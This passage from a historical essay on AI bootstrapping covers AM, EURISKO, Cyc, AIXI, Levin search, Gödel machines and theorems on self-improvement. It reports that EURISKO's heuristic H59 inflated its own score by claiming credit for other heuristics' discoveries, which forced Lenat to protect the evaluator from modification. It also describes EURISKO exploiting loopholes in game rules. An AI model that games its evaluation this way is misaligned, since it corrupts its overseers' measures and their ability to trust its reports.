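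In its longest run, which took an hour of processor time, AM defined about 200 new concepts, and Lenat judged about half of them reasonable. He had earlier described an hour's work more generously in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, as the rediscovery of hundreds of common concepts and theorems. AM found no new mathematics by itself. One of its conjectures, about numbers with unusually many divisors, surprised Lenat, but the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had found it first.

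The longer AM ran, the worse its ideas became. It defined numbers that are both odd and even. It noticed that 3, 5 and 7 seem to be the only three primes in a row spaced two apart, but missed the simple reason that one of any three numbers spaced this way is divisible by 3. Lenat first attributed the decline to AM having heuristics about sets but none about numbers. Heuristics for a general concept also applied to its special cases, so AM always had something to try, but their guidance grew vaguer as the concepts became more specialised. When Lenat added geometry concepts, AM made progress there and then deteriorated in the same way. Adding geometry heuristics by hand postponed the decline.

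AM therefore needed new heuristics for each new field but could not write them. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown said this appeared to be AM's ultimate limitation. Their explanation of why AM had worked at all was less flattering to the program.

AM stored each definition as a short program in Lisp, the main programming language of AI research at the time. It created new concepts by making small edits to these programs, such as swapping one term for another, dropping a condition or joining two programs. For instance, it could change "set" to "list" in the definition of "a set whose elements are all sets" and get a list of lists, another useful concept. Such edits often produced useful concepts because Lisp is closely related to mathematics. Many basic mathematical concepts take only a line or two of Lisp, so a small change to one has a good chance of producing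 another.

Longer definitions removed this advantage. Lenat estimated that a definition in AM's starting field was about twenty words long, and that each word could be any of around 100 concepts. That gives 100<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>40</sup>, possible definitions, nearly all of them worthless, compared with only a million three-word definitions. As AM built concepts out of other concepts, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page of code, and random-looking edits to code that long rarely produce anything meaningful. Friedberg's machine had faced the same problem from the start. AM avoided it for an hour because short Lisp programs could already express a good deal of mathematics.

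### Heuristics that rewrite heuristics

Lenat's remedy, which he tried from 1976, was to apply AM's heuristics to one another, since heuristics that could discover prime numbers might also discover better heuristics. The results were terrible. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, each often more than a page of Lisp, and almost any edit broke the heuristic.

Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that the solution took about six years. He divided each heuristic among dozens of narrow slots. One slot might hold a quick test of the heuristic's relevance, another a slower and more careful test, and another the concepts the heuristic would create. The average code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to three, and small edits became useful again. EURISKO also defined new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found. But Lenat first had to redesign the language to make heuristics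 as easy to edit as mathematical definitions had happened to be.

EURISKO treated a heuristic as just another concept, so one heuristic could examine, copy or alter another. In one case it generalised a heuristic called H12 because H12 had often succeeded. H12 first checked whether several conditions were all true, and EURISKO changed the "and" between them to "or". The new version's conditions were met far more often, but it was never useful in any additional situation. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic. It tested these rules cautiously, recorded how they performed, and eventually made two permanent.

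This is a small example of a system improving the way it improves itself. Lenat also ran the kind of comparison needed to show that such improvements help. In a simulation of evolving animals, mutations guided by heuristics produced rapid progress, while random mutations produced almost none. For example, EURISKO had identified traits that tended to change together in successful offspring, and it then changed them together.

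EURISKO was much less successful at improving its own code. Lisp has a quick equality test, EQ, which checks whether two names refer to the same object in memory, and a slower one, EQUAL, which compares contents. EURISKO found that EQ was a stricter form of EQUAL and began replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own program. This occasionally made the program faster but usually introduced errors. Lenat had also written the main control procedure, the part that mattered most for recursive self-improvement, in a form EURISKO could edit, but he reported that its attempts to do so had "always resulted in bugs".

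Another difficulty came from the way EURISKO rated its heuristics. Each had a score of up to 1,000, which rose when the heuristic contributed to valuable discoveries. One of the first that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see why its score was so high. It turned out that whenever another part of the program made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

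Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to stop, because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it. EURISKO thus needed a fixed evaluator, much as Samuel had needed to fix the value of a piece by hand. Another heuristic recommended deleting every machine-written heuristic. When EURISKO followed this recommendation, it happened to delete that same heuristic early on, which solved the problem.

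### Ninety-six small ships

EURISKO's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament based on the science-fiction game *Traveller*. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of warships, following more than a hundred pages of rules. A fleet could contain up to 100 ships, and each ship had about 50 adjustable features, many with around ten possible values. The fighting involved few tactical decisions, so the player with the better fleet usually won.

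Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, along with a respectable starting fleet of about twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between the old and new versions, and looked for rules that explained why the winner had won. It then used those rules to choose further changes. This took about 1,300 hours of processor time. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that he never played *Traveller* by hand.

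The result was a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Experienced players, most of whom had brought around twenty fast ships with one enormous gun each, laughed at it. In a typical first exchange of fire, EURISKO's fleet lost 15 ships and sank five, which left 81 against 15. Three exchanges later, 46 ships remained against one. EURISKO won the 1981 tournament, and most of its opponents surrendered within a round or two.

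Some of EURISKO's ideas came from accidents. In one simulation, a tiny, fast lifeboat survived because none of the enemy's guns could hit it, so EURISKO included a similar ship in every later fleet. It also found a loophole in the casualty rule, under which each hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 aboard, still enough to run the ship.

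The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to eliminate such tricks, and EURISKO won again with very fast ships that had no armour. This second victory is better evidence of learning than the first, because some general rules it had learned still helped after most of its 1981 designs had become illegal or useless. One of these rules recommended choices that are nearly but not quite extreme. Lenat doubted that much of what EURISKO had learned would apply to real ships, because most of its discoveries exploited flaws in the game's rules.

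It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the program. Lenat checked its work about every twelve hours of running time, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He divided the credit "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and thought that neither could have won alone. The game's designers had used a different computer method, linear programming, and concluded that about twenty giant ships were best. But nobody gave a simple program the same 1,300 hours to try random changes and keep the winners, the kind of comparison Lenat made in his evolution experiment. So we don't know how much of the win came from EURISKO's heuristics and how much from the sheer number of simulated battles.

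EURISKO also designed components for three-dimensional computer chips. It spent about ten times as many hours on this task and found a small device that performed two logical operations at once. It did worse in mathematics. After 500 hours it had added 11 valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful new rule for sets or numbers.

Lenat concluded that automated discovery works best in fields that people have barely explored and that a computer can simulate. A simulation gives the program an external check on every idea, but it also limits what the program can find. In Lenat's example, a program that experiments with a simulation of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but could never discover Einstein's. EURISKO could move from designing fleets to designing chips because people gave it new concepts and a new way of testing ideas each time.

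### What outsiders could check

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published the main criticism of AM in 1984, in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*. They argued that AI researchers often build impressive programs without making clear which ideas are responsible for the results. Lenat's thesis described a simple, uniform procedure that relied only on general heuristics. Ritchie and Hanna compared that description with the details in the thesis and found that the procedure was less uniform than described and that some important steps were obscure. One was the step from "same length" to numbers, for which AM seemed to have special help.

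A well-chosen rule can hide an answer inside a program. Lenat knew this danger and said he had left out any heuristic that could guide AM in only one situation. But AM had a separate group of heuristics for the operation that produced numbers, and outsiders could not test the program without those heuristics.

Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in the same issue of the journal. They attributed many of the discrepancies to the difficulty of summarising Lisp code in English, and said their account of Lisp and mathematics was the real explanation of AM's success. That account makes AM more believable because it doesn't assume any hidden ingenuity in the program. With it, Lenat and Brown also conceded that AM's power came partly from a choice of language that the thesis had not identified as important, which was much of what the critics wanted to know.

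The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, was kinder to Lenat, pointing out that AI researchers rarely went back to a famous program to explain its problems. But Haase agreed that AM had not fulfilled its promise and that no generation of automated mathematicians had followed it.

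Lenat never released EURISKO's code. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a 2009 LessWrong post, complained that nobody had reproduced the program's results and that its main loop was unclear even to a programmer who had read one of the papers. AM and EURISKO had become critics' most common examples of the "bootstrap fallacy", although Hall thought they had come closer than anything else to the kind of learning people wanted.

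After Lenat's death in 2023, the code turned up in an archive of old Stanford computer files. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* recounts that the files had been behind a password during his lifetime and that a search for filenames printed in his thesis found them. A programmer known as seveno4 then got EURISKO running "with almost no changes" on a revived version of its original Lisp system. The instructions seveno4 published in *EURISKO* explain how to compile and start the program but report no discoveries. The revival shows that EURISKO was a real, working program, but not that it could repeat its successes without Lenat choosing among its heuristics. Lenat also did the fleet work on Xerox machines, so the Stanford files may not match the version that won.

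### A program that must know a great deal before it can learn

Unlike his critics, Lenat concluded that EURISKO needed broader knowledge. He had expected new heuristics to come mainly from making old ones more general or more specific, but analogy with heuristics from other fields worked better in his experiments. EURISKO had detailed descriptions of only a few small subjects to draw analogies from, whereas a person designing a fleet can draw on subjects as different as chess and beehives. Lenat therefore wanted to give a program the background knowledge that every adult has, and at first he intended the result, Cyc, to assist EURISKO.

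Cyc began in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, that American technology companies had formed to compete with Japan. A separate company, Cycorp, took over in the mid-1990s. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum set out the reasoning in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991). They argued that people learn at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knows almost nothing can learn almost nothing. They proposed three stages:

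1. People enter a large body of common knowledge by hand.
2. Once the program has enough of it, the program learns faster by reading than people can teach it by hand.
3. When it has caught up with what people know, it makes discoveries of its own.

Lenat expected the crossover from the first stage to the second to come in the mid-1990s. The project was the first large-scale attempt to act on the size reply, and it required a large amount of supplied knowledge.

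A simple model shows what the forecast depended on. Suppose people can enter *h* facts a year, and a program that already has *K* facts can learn another *rK* a year by reading. Reading overtakes typing when

*K* = *h* / *r*.

If people enter 100,000 facts a year and every ten facts allow the program to learn one more each year, the crossover comes at a million facts, and after that the program's knowledge grows exponentially. If it takes 10,000 facts to gain one more, the crossover comes at a billion. Nobody had measured *r* or knew whether it stayed constant as the program grew.

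The facts were too obvious for an encyclopedia to mention. If a text says that Napoleon died and that Wellington was saddened, a reader assumes that Wellington was alive at the time, that he heard the news, and that Napoleon stayed dead. Cyc's staff looked for such assumptions and wrote them in a formal language based on logic, with assertions such as "every tree is a plant" or "a person must be awake to eat". An inference program then combined these assertions to reach conclusions.

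Building knowledge by hand was harder than it sounds. In their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville describe how Cyc misread a story about a man named Fred shaving. Cyc had an assertion that people have no electrical parts, but because Fred was holding an electric razor, it concluded that "Fred while shaving" had electrical parts and asked whether he was still a person. Someone could fix that by adding another assertion, but many such gaps remained, and nobody could list them in advance.

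Some assertions also contradicted each other, such as "vampires do not exist" and "Dracula is a vampire". Cyc's designers handled this by dividing the knowledge into thousands of "microtheories", each with its own assumptions, so that one could describe the real world and another the novel *Dracula*. The program then had to determine which microtheories applied to a given question.

### Whether knowledge is a list of facts

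Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox, reviewed Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He agreed that intelligence needs a great deal of knowledge, but objected that they had jumped from this broad idea to a specific plan for storing facts without a theory of what knowledge is. If the plan rested on a wrong idea of knowledge, entering more facts would not help.

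Smith doubted that people's knowledge consists mainly of explicit statements. What a statement means depends on who uses it, where and for what purpose. "The shop is close" might be true for a driver and false for someone on crutches. Much of what people know is the ability to do things and to keep track of the world around them. Someone who can ride a bicycle may be unable to describe how. A person who reads about milk can also look in the refrigerator and smell it, whereas Cyc's symbols were connected to other symbols but had almost no connection to the things they stood for.

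Microtheories partly answered this objection by letting an assertion hold in some contexts but not others. But someone still had to write down each context, which was more of the same work. Lenat and Feigenbaum regarded AI as an experimental science and thought they should settle the matter by building the system and seeing whether it worked. That was reasonable in 1991, provided that some result would count as failure.

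### Cyc after the forecast date

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the project in April 1994, near the expected crossover. He saw Cyc search a collection of photographs by their captions. A request for someone relaxing produced a picture of men in beachwear holding surfboards, although the caption didn't mention relaxation. Pratt had also prepared a long list of everyday questions, but there was time for only a few, and Cyc lacked some of the simple facts it needed to answer them.

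A more direct comparison came from Project Halo, a contest in the early 2000s funded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Three teams had a few months to encode about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook, and their programs then answered questions like those American schools set for advanced pupils. Cycorp's system started with by far the most general knowledge but scored lowest. The other programs needed only the chemistry. Common sense gave no advantage in this subject, though it may still be useful elsewhere. All three teams also had to translate the textbook by hand, which cost roughly $10,000 a page.

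Cycorp tried to automate reading. In *Searching for Common Sense* (2005), Cynthia Matuszek and colleagues described a system that took an incomplete assertion, such as one missing the place where an organisation was founded, and turned it into phrases for a web search. It then converted the results into Cyc's language and discarded any that contradicted Cyc's existing knowledge. That knowledge helped the system learn, as Lenat had predicted, but the system could only fill blanks that people had defined, and a person reviewed the results.

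Lenat died on 31 August 2023. By then Cyc could carry out long chains of reasoning and show each step, such as working out what Juliet expected Romeo to believe after she drank the sleeping potion. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, had used it to help researchers find patients who met complicated criteria. General logical inference was too slow for this much knowledge, so Cyc relied on more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules written by people. Cyc's code had grown large along with the knowledge supplied to it.

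Cyc still could not turn ordinary text into reliable assertions without help. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), one of Lenat's last papers, he and Gary Marcus suggested that language models might do some of this work.

Estimates of the effort needed to build Cyc rose greatly. A 1986 forecast put the whole job at 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. In 1995 Lenat reported about a million assertions after 100 person-years of work. Yuxi Liu's history *Cyc* (2025) put the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

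| | Assertions or rules | Person-years | Assertions per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 forecast for the whole job | 250,000 | 350 | about 700 |
| Reported in 1995 | about 1 million | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| Total in Liu's history | about 30 million | about 2,000 | about 15,000 |

If Cyc had reached the crossover and begun to learn mostly by reading, assertions per person-year, shown in the last column, should have risen steeply. They rose by about half over nearly thirty years. The comparison is imperfect, because the totals may count different things and many employees worked on customers' projects or on the inference program, but exponential growth would still be obvious. The total labour was two-thirds of the 3,000 person-years that Turing estimated for writing an adult mind by hand.

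The forecast was wrong. Cyc grew to 120 times the size Lenat had once thought sufficient, and people still had to supply or check its knowledge. Language models have since learned from ordinary text without anyone first entering common sense as logical assertions. This is evidence against the claim that the starting knowledge must be built by hand, but it doesn't settle how much a program must have learned before it can understand what it reads.

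Lenat's broader claim, that some amount of hand-entered knowledge would be enough, has not been tested, and perhaps can't be. He never committed to a size at which failure would prove him wrong, so a defender can always say that Cyc needed to be larger. Cycorp could have tested a weaker version of the claim at any time by having Cyc read the same text with a tenth, a half and all of its knowledge and comparing how much it learned correctly. That would have given an estimate of *r* long before the crossover. But as Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus pointed out in a 2015 review of research on common sense, nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc.

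The third stage also went untested. Lenat had wanted a program like EURISKO to make discoveries by drawing analogies across everything people know. He spent four decades assembling that knowledge but published no experiment in which a discovery program used it.

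## 1964 to 2010: Proofs about how small a general learner can be

Forty years of additions to Cyc did not settle how much a program must contain before it can learn the rest. Mathematicians approached the same question by asking how short a general learning program could be. They found one-line definitions of a general learner, but no computer can carry them out. They also proved that, under some conditions, a general learner has to be large.

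### A one-line predictor

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, published a general method of prediction in 1964. The task is to look at a string of bits, *x*, and predict the next bit. Solomonoff's method considers every program whose output begins with *x* and gives a program *p* of length ℓ(*p*) bits a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. The total is

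M(*x*) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>, summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*,

and the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(*x*1)/M(*x*), where *x*1 means *x* followed by a 1.

Suppose only two programs fit the data so far. One is 10 bits long and continues with 0, and the other is 13 bits long and continues with 1. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the method gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If the next bit is 1, the method rules out the shorter program and predicts with the longer one. M(*x*) is roughly 2<sup>−K(*x*)</sup>, as *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) notes, so the method favours strings with low Kolmogorov complexity.

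If a program *k* bits long generates the data and this predictor always guesses the likelier bit, it makes at most *k* mistakes, however long the sequence runs. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, the weight of the true program, because that program always fits the data.

Nobody can compute M(*x*), because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print *x*, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always tell whether a program will ever finish. Running the programs for longer gives better estimates, but there is no general way to know how good an estimate is. Hall found this encouraging, because nothing seems to stop people from building better and better approximations. That is true, but it leaves out how much program text or compute each improvement would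 take.

### From prediction to action

In 2000 Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory to define an agent that Hutter later named AIXI. In each cycle *k* the agent takes an action *a<sub>k</sub>*, and its environment returns an observation *o<sub>k</sub>* and a numerical reward *r<sub>k</sub>*. The agent's life ends at cycle *m*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule for choosing an action as

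*a<sub>k</sub>* = arg max<sub>*a<sub>k</sub>*</sub> Σ<sub>*o<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub>*</sub> … max<sub>*a<sub>m</sub>*</sub> Σ<sub>*o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>*</sub> (*r<sub>k</sub>* + … + *r<sub>m</sub>*) Σ<sub>*q*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that could be the environment, because it would have produced everything the agent has seen in response to everything the agent has done. Shorter programs get more weight, as before. The brackets contain the total reward for the rest of the agent's life. The alternating maximums and sums cover every possible future, taking the best action at each of the agent's turns and averaging over the environment's possible responses.

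Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and two candidate environments, and it gives the simpler one eight times the weight of the other. One lever gives a reward of 1 only in the simpler environment, and a second lever gives a reward of 20 only in the other. The expected rewards are 8/9 and 20/9, so AIXI pulls the second lever even though it will probably get nothing.

Hutter calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem but says it is more a definition than an algorithm. He sees no reason why intelligence should not have a short description, since a one-line equation can generate endlessly detailed fractals. AIXI is an extreme version of Turing's child machine because it starts with almost no knowledge of the world. A robot that used it would need a teacher at first, or it would "simply run out of battery".

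AIXI is incomputable for the same reason as Solomonoff's predictor. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) therefore defines a version that considers only programs of up to *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per cycle. Choosing one action still takes about *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps. If *l* is 100, that is about 10<sup>30</sup> times as long as running one program for *t* steps.

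Researchers later built an approximation of AIXI that runs on ordinary computers. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without anyone telling it the rules. To make this feasible, its designers replaced the set of all programs with a much narrower set of models that predict from recent events, and sampled possible futures instead of examining all of them. This is good evidence that one short method can learn several games, but the approximation lacks the generality that made AIXI interesting.

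### What it costs to try every program

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a short procedure for solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as splitting a number into its prime factors. The procedure, called Levin search, runs all possible programs side by side and checks whatever they print. A program of length ℓ gets a 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> share of the time, so a 10-bit program gets twice as much time as an 11-bit one.

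An ordinary computer can do this in phases. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a version in which phase *i* runs each sufficiently short program for 2<sup>*i*−ℓ</sup> steps, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and an 8-bit program gets four. If no program works, the next phase doubles the number of steps each one gets.

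Suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps. It first gets enough time in phase 30, when its allowance is 1,024 steps. By then the search has used between one and two billion steps, at least a million times as many as the program needed. In general, the search multiplies the running time by about 2<sup>ℓ</sup>. The table shows this effect for a program that needs 1,000 steps, on a computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second.

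| Length of the program | Multiplier | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 10<sup>6</sup> | about a billionth of a second |
| 60 bits | about 10<sup>18</sup> | about 20 minutes |
| 100 bits | about 10<sup>30</sup> | about 40 million years |

A hundred bits is less than 13 characters of text. Samuel's checkers program was about 245,000 bits long, so its multiplier has roughly 74,000 digits.

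The multiplier does not grow with the size of the problem, so theorists treat it as a constant and usually ignore it. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) says it is why Levin search has so little practical use. McAllester (2020), in *AGI*, a set of lecture slides on bootstrapping, points out that if any fast algorithm exists for a problem whose solutions are quick to check, Levin search is also fast on that problem, apart from this constant. In that sense, a general method has been known since 1973, but people lack the compute to use it.

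Hutter removed most of the multiplier by searching for programs that provably give the right answer within a stated time. His method spends most of its time running the one with the shortest proven time limit. According to *The New AI*, the remaining slowdown can be made arbitrarily small, but the proof search adds a fixed delay that may be just as impractical.

Jürgen Schmidhuber tried instead to save work by reusing old solutions. His *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* works through a series of problems, spending about half its time on programs that begin with its latest successful program and the rest on new ones. It found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks. McAllester notes that the search is still exponential and had produced nothing useful by 2020. Reuse helps only when the next solution is close to the last one, so someone still has to supply a good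 series of problems.

Searching for general intelligence is also hard because nobody has a quick way to check for it. In *The AGINAO Self-Programming Engine*, Skaba (2018) contrasts this with factoring, where a computer can check an answer by multiplying the factors together. Skaba suggests that each candidate seed program might need about three years of experience before anyone could tell whether it worked. There are about a million 20-bit strings, so testing them one after another would take about three million years.

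### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

Levin search never improves how it searches, but *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that could. One part of the program interacts with the world using any ordinary learning method. Another part searches for proofs about the whole program, including the proof searcher itself. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code and whatever people know about the environment. The axioms also define utility, usually as the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

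The proof searcher looks for a piece of new code and a proof that

utility of switching to the new code now > utility of carrying on as before.

Once it finds both, the machine runs the new code, which may replace any part of the machine's code, including the proof searcher. The alternative, carrying on as before, includes searching for better code, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls every such rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms.

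This design would pass the test of getting better at improving itself, since a faster proof searcher would find later improvements sooner. But the guarantee covers only the rewrites the machine makes. If the machine never finds a proof, it runs its initial code forever, and the theorem still holds.

Some proofs should be easy. If new code makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that switching is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility. Proving that a new way of learning will earn more reward in an unfamiliar world is much harder, because the axioms would have to describe that world well enough to support a conclusion about the rest of the machine's lifetime. Experiments help only if the axioms also specify how to infer future rewards from past results.

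Finding a proof takes a lot of computation even when a fairly simple one exists. The machine begins with a form of Levin search over programs that write proofs. If its language has 64 instructions and the right proof-writing program is 20 instructions long, the search takes about 64<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>36</sup>, times as long as running that program. Schmidhuber hoped that an early rewrite would speed up later searches, but the machine has to find that first rewrite with the original, slow search.

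Some improvements cannot be proved. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Löb's theorem, a related result that Yampolskiy lists among the obstacles to self-improvement, implies that such a system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. This is a problem for a machine that is meant to install a successor and let it act on the successor's own proofs.

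Schmidhuber's argument that these limits should not worry anyone is unconvincing. He says people can't do much with an unprovable improvement either, but engineers constantly adopt improvements they have tested and can't prove. One of his own earlier programs kept changes to itself as long as its rewards kept coming faster, and otherwise undid them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding system from 2025, also relies on tests instead of proofs.

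Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, also worked without proofs. Their system began with a small handwritten seed and learned to hold a conversation by watching people talk. They assumed that every such system needs some built-in knowledge, and they did not let their system rewrite the part that manages its motivations, much as Lenat had protected part of EURISKO from its own heuristics.

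### Legg's theorem

In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved that no short, computable predictor is nearly as general as Solomonoff's, which is short but incomputable. His paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* defines a predictor as a program that takes any finite string of bits and always finishes with a guess at the next bit. A predictor can learn a sequence if, after some point, all its guesses are correct. It may use as much time, memory and data as it needs.

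The theorem is that there is a constant *c*, which depends only on the programming language, such that for every number *n*, any predictor *p* that can learn every computable sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to *n* satisfies

K(*p*) > *n* − *c*.

The proof takes an arbitrary predictor and constructs a sequence that it always gets wrong. The first bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses when given the empty string, and each later bit is the opposite of what it guesses when given all the bits so far. For example, a very simple predictor that starts by guessing 0 and from then on guesses that the last bit will repeat fails on the very simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

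A program for generating the sequence needs only the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(*p*) + *c*. The predictor can't learn this sequence. If it can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n*, this one must have a complexity greater than *n*, so *n* < K(*p*) + *c*.

Legg also proved that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough. Nearly all of its length encodes the number of programs up to *n* bits long that go on printing forever. The predictor runs all the programs up to that length until that many have printed enough bits, and can then ignore the others. But there is no general procedure for computing this number, so nobody could write the predictor for large *n*. Once *n* reaches roughly 1,000, nobody can even prove from the usual kinds of axioms that any particular predictor works.

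The apparently strong support for the size reply depends on some very strange sequences. Legg found that one small, fixed predictor can learn any sequence for which some program generates the *n*th bit in fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, once *n* is large enough. When *n* is 300, that limit allows 10<sup>90</sup> steps. Sequences that need a large predictor exceed the limit again and again, so no practical process would ever generate much of one.

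The small predictor makes up for its short program with more computation. To predict the bit after the first 100, it runs every program up to 100 bits long for 2<sup>101</sup> steps each, or about 6 × 10<sup>60</sup> steps in all. Limiting the predictor's time brings the original problem back. Whatever the limit, reversing each of the predictor's guesses produces a sequence that defeats it, and generating that sequence takes hardly longer than making the guesses. But a sequence designed to defeat one particular program is a worst case, and a predictor could fail on it and still do well on everything people care about.

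### How much a program can add to itself

Legg's theorem would be no obstacle to bootstrapping if a short program could simply rewrite itself into a sufficiently complex one. But without input or randomness, a program's complexity grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rewrites, and the same bound applies to individual steps of computation. The original program and the number of steps, *t*, are enough to specify everything in its memory. Writing *t* takes about log<sub>2</sub> *t* bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends, so

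K(memory after *t* steps) ≤ K(program) + log<sub>2</sub> *t* + 2 log<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *t* + *c*.

For 10<sup>12</sup> steps, log<sub>2</sub> *t* is about 40 bits, and the marker adds about 11 more. For a computer that had performed 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second since the Big Bang, log<sub>2</sub> *t* would be about 118 bits.

Together with Legg's theorem, this limits what bootstrapping in isolation can achieve. Ignoring constants, a 1,000-bit seed that runs for a trillion steps can't turn itself into a predictor that learns every sequence up to a complexity of 2,000, however it rewrites itself. But the limit concerns the same strange sequences as Legg's theorem.

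The bound is less strict than some writers have made it sound. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* states that a closed system without true randomness can never increase in Kolmogorov complexity, but Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample on a mailing list in 2008, which McCabe (2008) quotes in a reply to *Is there a model for RSI?*. In it, a machine builds a copy of itself with a model number one higher, and each copy does the same. The line of copies never ends, but only finitely many machines are as simple as the original, so some machine must eventually build one more complex than itself. The increase is tiny because the only new information is the model number.

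Yudkowsky's main argument still holds after this correction. Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of ability, since adding random bits to a program makes it more complex but no more capable. A short program could in principle simulate a universe in which civilisations evolve and do mathematics for billions of years, and the simulation would be no more complex than the program and the number of steps together. McCabe points out that a billion PCs are only slightly more complex than one but can do far more work. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* adds that a program can improve by finding a faster way to do what it already does.

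The game-playing program AlphaZero became a far stronger chess player than any person by playing against itself, given only the rules. It could never have worked out the boiling point of mercury that way, because the rules of chess don't determine it. A closed program can become much better at using the information it has, but it needs outside data to learn about the rest of the world.

### Mahoney's self-improving programs

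The computer scientist Matt Mahoney tried to define self-improvement precisely enough to prove things about it. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), he asked for a simulation of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in which agents with less than human intelligence improve themselves without an outside test of their intelligence. He knew of no such simulation, and wondered why people should believe they were close to achieving RSI if they couldn't build a simple model of it.

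He then proposed his own model, which Yampolskiy describes. In it, a goal is a function that gives every possible output a score. A program has that goal if giving it more time never lowers its score and always eventually raises it. Roughly, one program improves on another if it can score higher in the same time. A program is self-improving if, on a special input, it prints a program that improves on it, which prints a better one, and so on forever.

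This definition is easy to satisfy. For example, if the goal is to print a large number, version *i* of a program can count upward in steps of *i*. Each version does better than the last and can print the next version. The program does not become more intelligent. Only one number in it changes, which is also why its complexity grows so slowly. Mahoney called his example program "rather trivial". In a message that Denis (2008) quoted on the same mailing list, Mahoney conceded that his definitions did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program with a goal.

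Yampolskiy concludes from Mahoney's logarithmic bound that self-improving programs would gain very little knowledge in practice. This is true of information about the outside world, but not of skill. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018) used a different definition and got a more hopeful result. In simulations of a restricted case, the running time grew only with the logarithm of the number of possible programs. For a space of 2<sup>100</sup> programs, that means a time proportional to 100 instead of about 10<sup>30</sup>. A search can be this fast only if each attempt reveals a lot about where to look next, and Friedberg's machine lacked that information.

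### Why a learner needs a bias

In the 1990s, David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which make precise the argument that every learner must prefer some patterns over others. Suppose a learner must discover a yes-or-no rule about three-bit inputs and has seen the answers for five of the eight possible inputs. The other three answers can be filled in eight ways, all of which fit what it has seen. Any guess for an unseen input is right in four of those eight cases. Averaged over all possible rules, every learner therefore gets half of the unseen answers right, including a learner that always guesses against the pattern.

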